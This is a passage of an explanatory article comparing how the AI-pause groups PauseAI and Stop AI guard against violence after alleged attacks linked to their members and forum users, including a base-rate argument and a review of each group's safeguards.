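Lubrano also warned against confusing groups that want to destroy technology by force with those that want regulation or a pause. PauseAI and Stop AI both belong with the peaceful groups, even though Stop AI wants much more than a pause. Lubrano thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. His distinction works well for organisations but less well for individuals, since anyone can read a peaceful group's forum and conclude that violence is justified.

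### What this means for PauseAI's rule

PauseAI's defenders could reasonably point out that Kirchner was one of the leaders of Stop AI, the group that breaks the law, while Moreno-Gama only posted on PauseAI's server. If one in 10,000 people who are very afraid of AI turned violent (an invented figure), a server with 10,000 such people would contain one on average, so we would learn little about PauseAI from finding Moreno-Gama on it. A group of 20, about the number who came to Stop AI's press conference in June, would have only a 0.2% chance of containing one. Kirchner's alleged conduct is therefore better evidence about Stop AI than Moreno-Gama's is about PauseAI.

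It is still only one case, and the coincidence looks more striking than it is because the case is part of why critics became interested in Stop AI's record. The calculation also can't show whether a group makes people violent or attracts people already prone to violence. If Stop AI changed Kirchner, a rule like PauseAI's might have prevented what happened. If he was already prone to violence, the rule only kept him out of PauseAI, which protected PauseAI's reputation without making OpenAI's staff any safer and may have cut him off from people who would have urged restraint.

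Moreno-Gama's case shows that a ban on illegal protest can't protect a group from someone who only uses its public forum. It doesn't show that the rule failed, because the rule mainly governs what volunteers do at protests, and he never went to one.

### The safeguards each group has described

After the lockdown in November 2025, PauseAI US described how it controls its protests. Besides the agreement that volunteers sign, it consults the authorities and any security staff at the site in advance. Organisers turn away signs with words or images that could suggest violence, such as blood, and one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the sidewalk. These precautions could stop a protest from getting out of hand, but they wouldn't detect someone planning an attack at home.

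PauseAI relies more on its moderators because anyone can join its server. After the attack on Altman's home, it promised to keep moderating its community spaces and invited investigators to get in touch, but it announced no new checks on people who join. It argued that no organisation can predict what everyone on a public server will do. This is true, but moderators could still look more closely at someone they have already warned.

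Stop AI's changes respond more directly to what happened with Kirchner. Besides sharing out the leadership and talking less about doom, the group was trying to build a stronger internal culture and understand how to prevent a repeat, Kaufmyn told Morgan. At its last public event of 2025, a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, members prayed for AI company employees and called their lives "sacred". Outsiders can't check these changes as easily as a signed agreement, but an agreement probably wouldn't have helped Kirchner much.

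Stop AI's forum has a clear rule against talk of violence. But the group didn't mention anyone asking Moreno-Gama why he wanted to know about it in its account of him. His question was poor grounds for calling the police, but sending him a private message would have taken very little effort.

Stop AI has also left some doubt about whether Kirchner could return. In June, Kaufmyn appealed to him on camera, saying they could all learn from past mistakes and "go forward in unity and fight this together". Her appeal was kind and might encourage him to get in touch. But the group expelled him for an alleged assault, and it doesn't appear to have said what he would have to do before it worked with him again.
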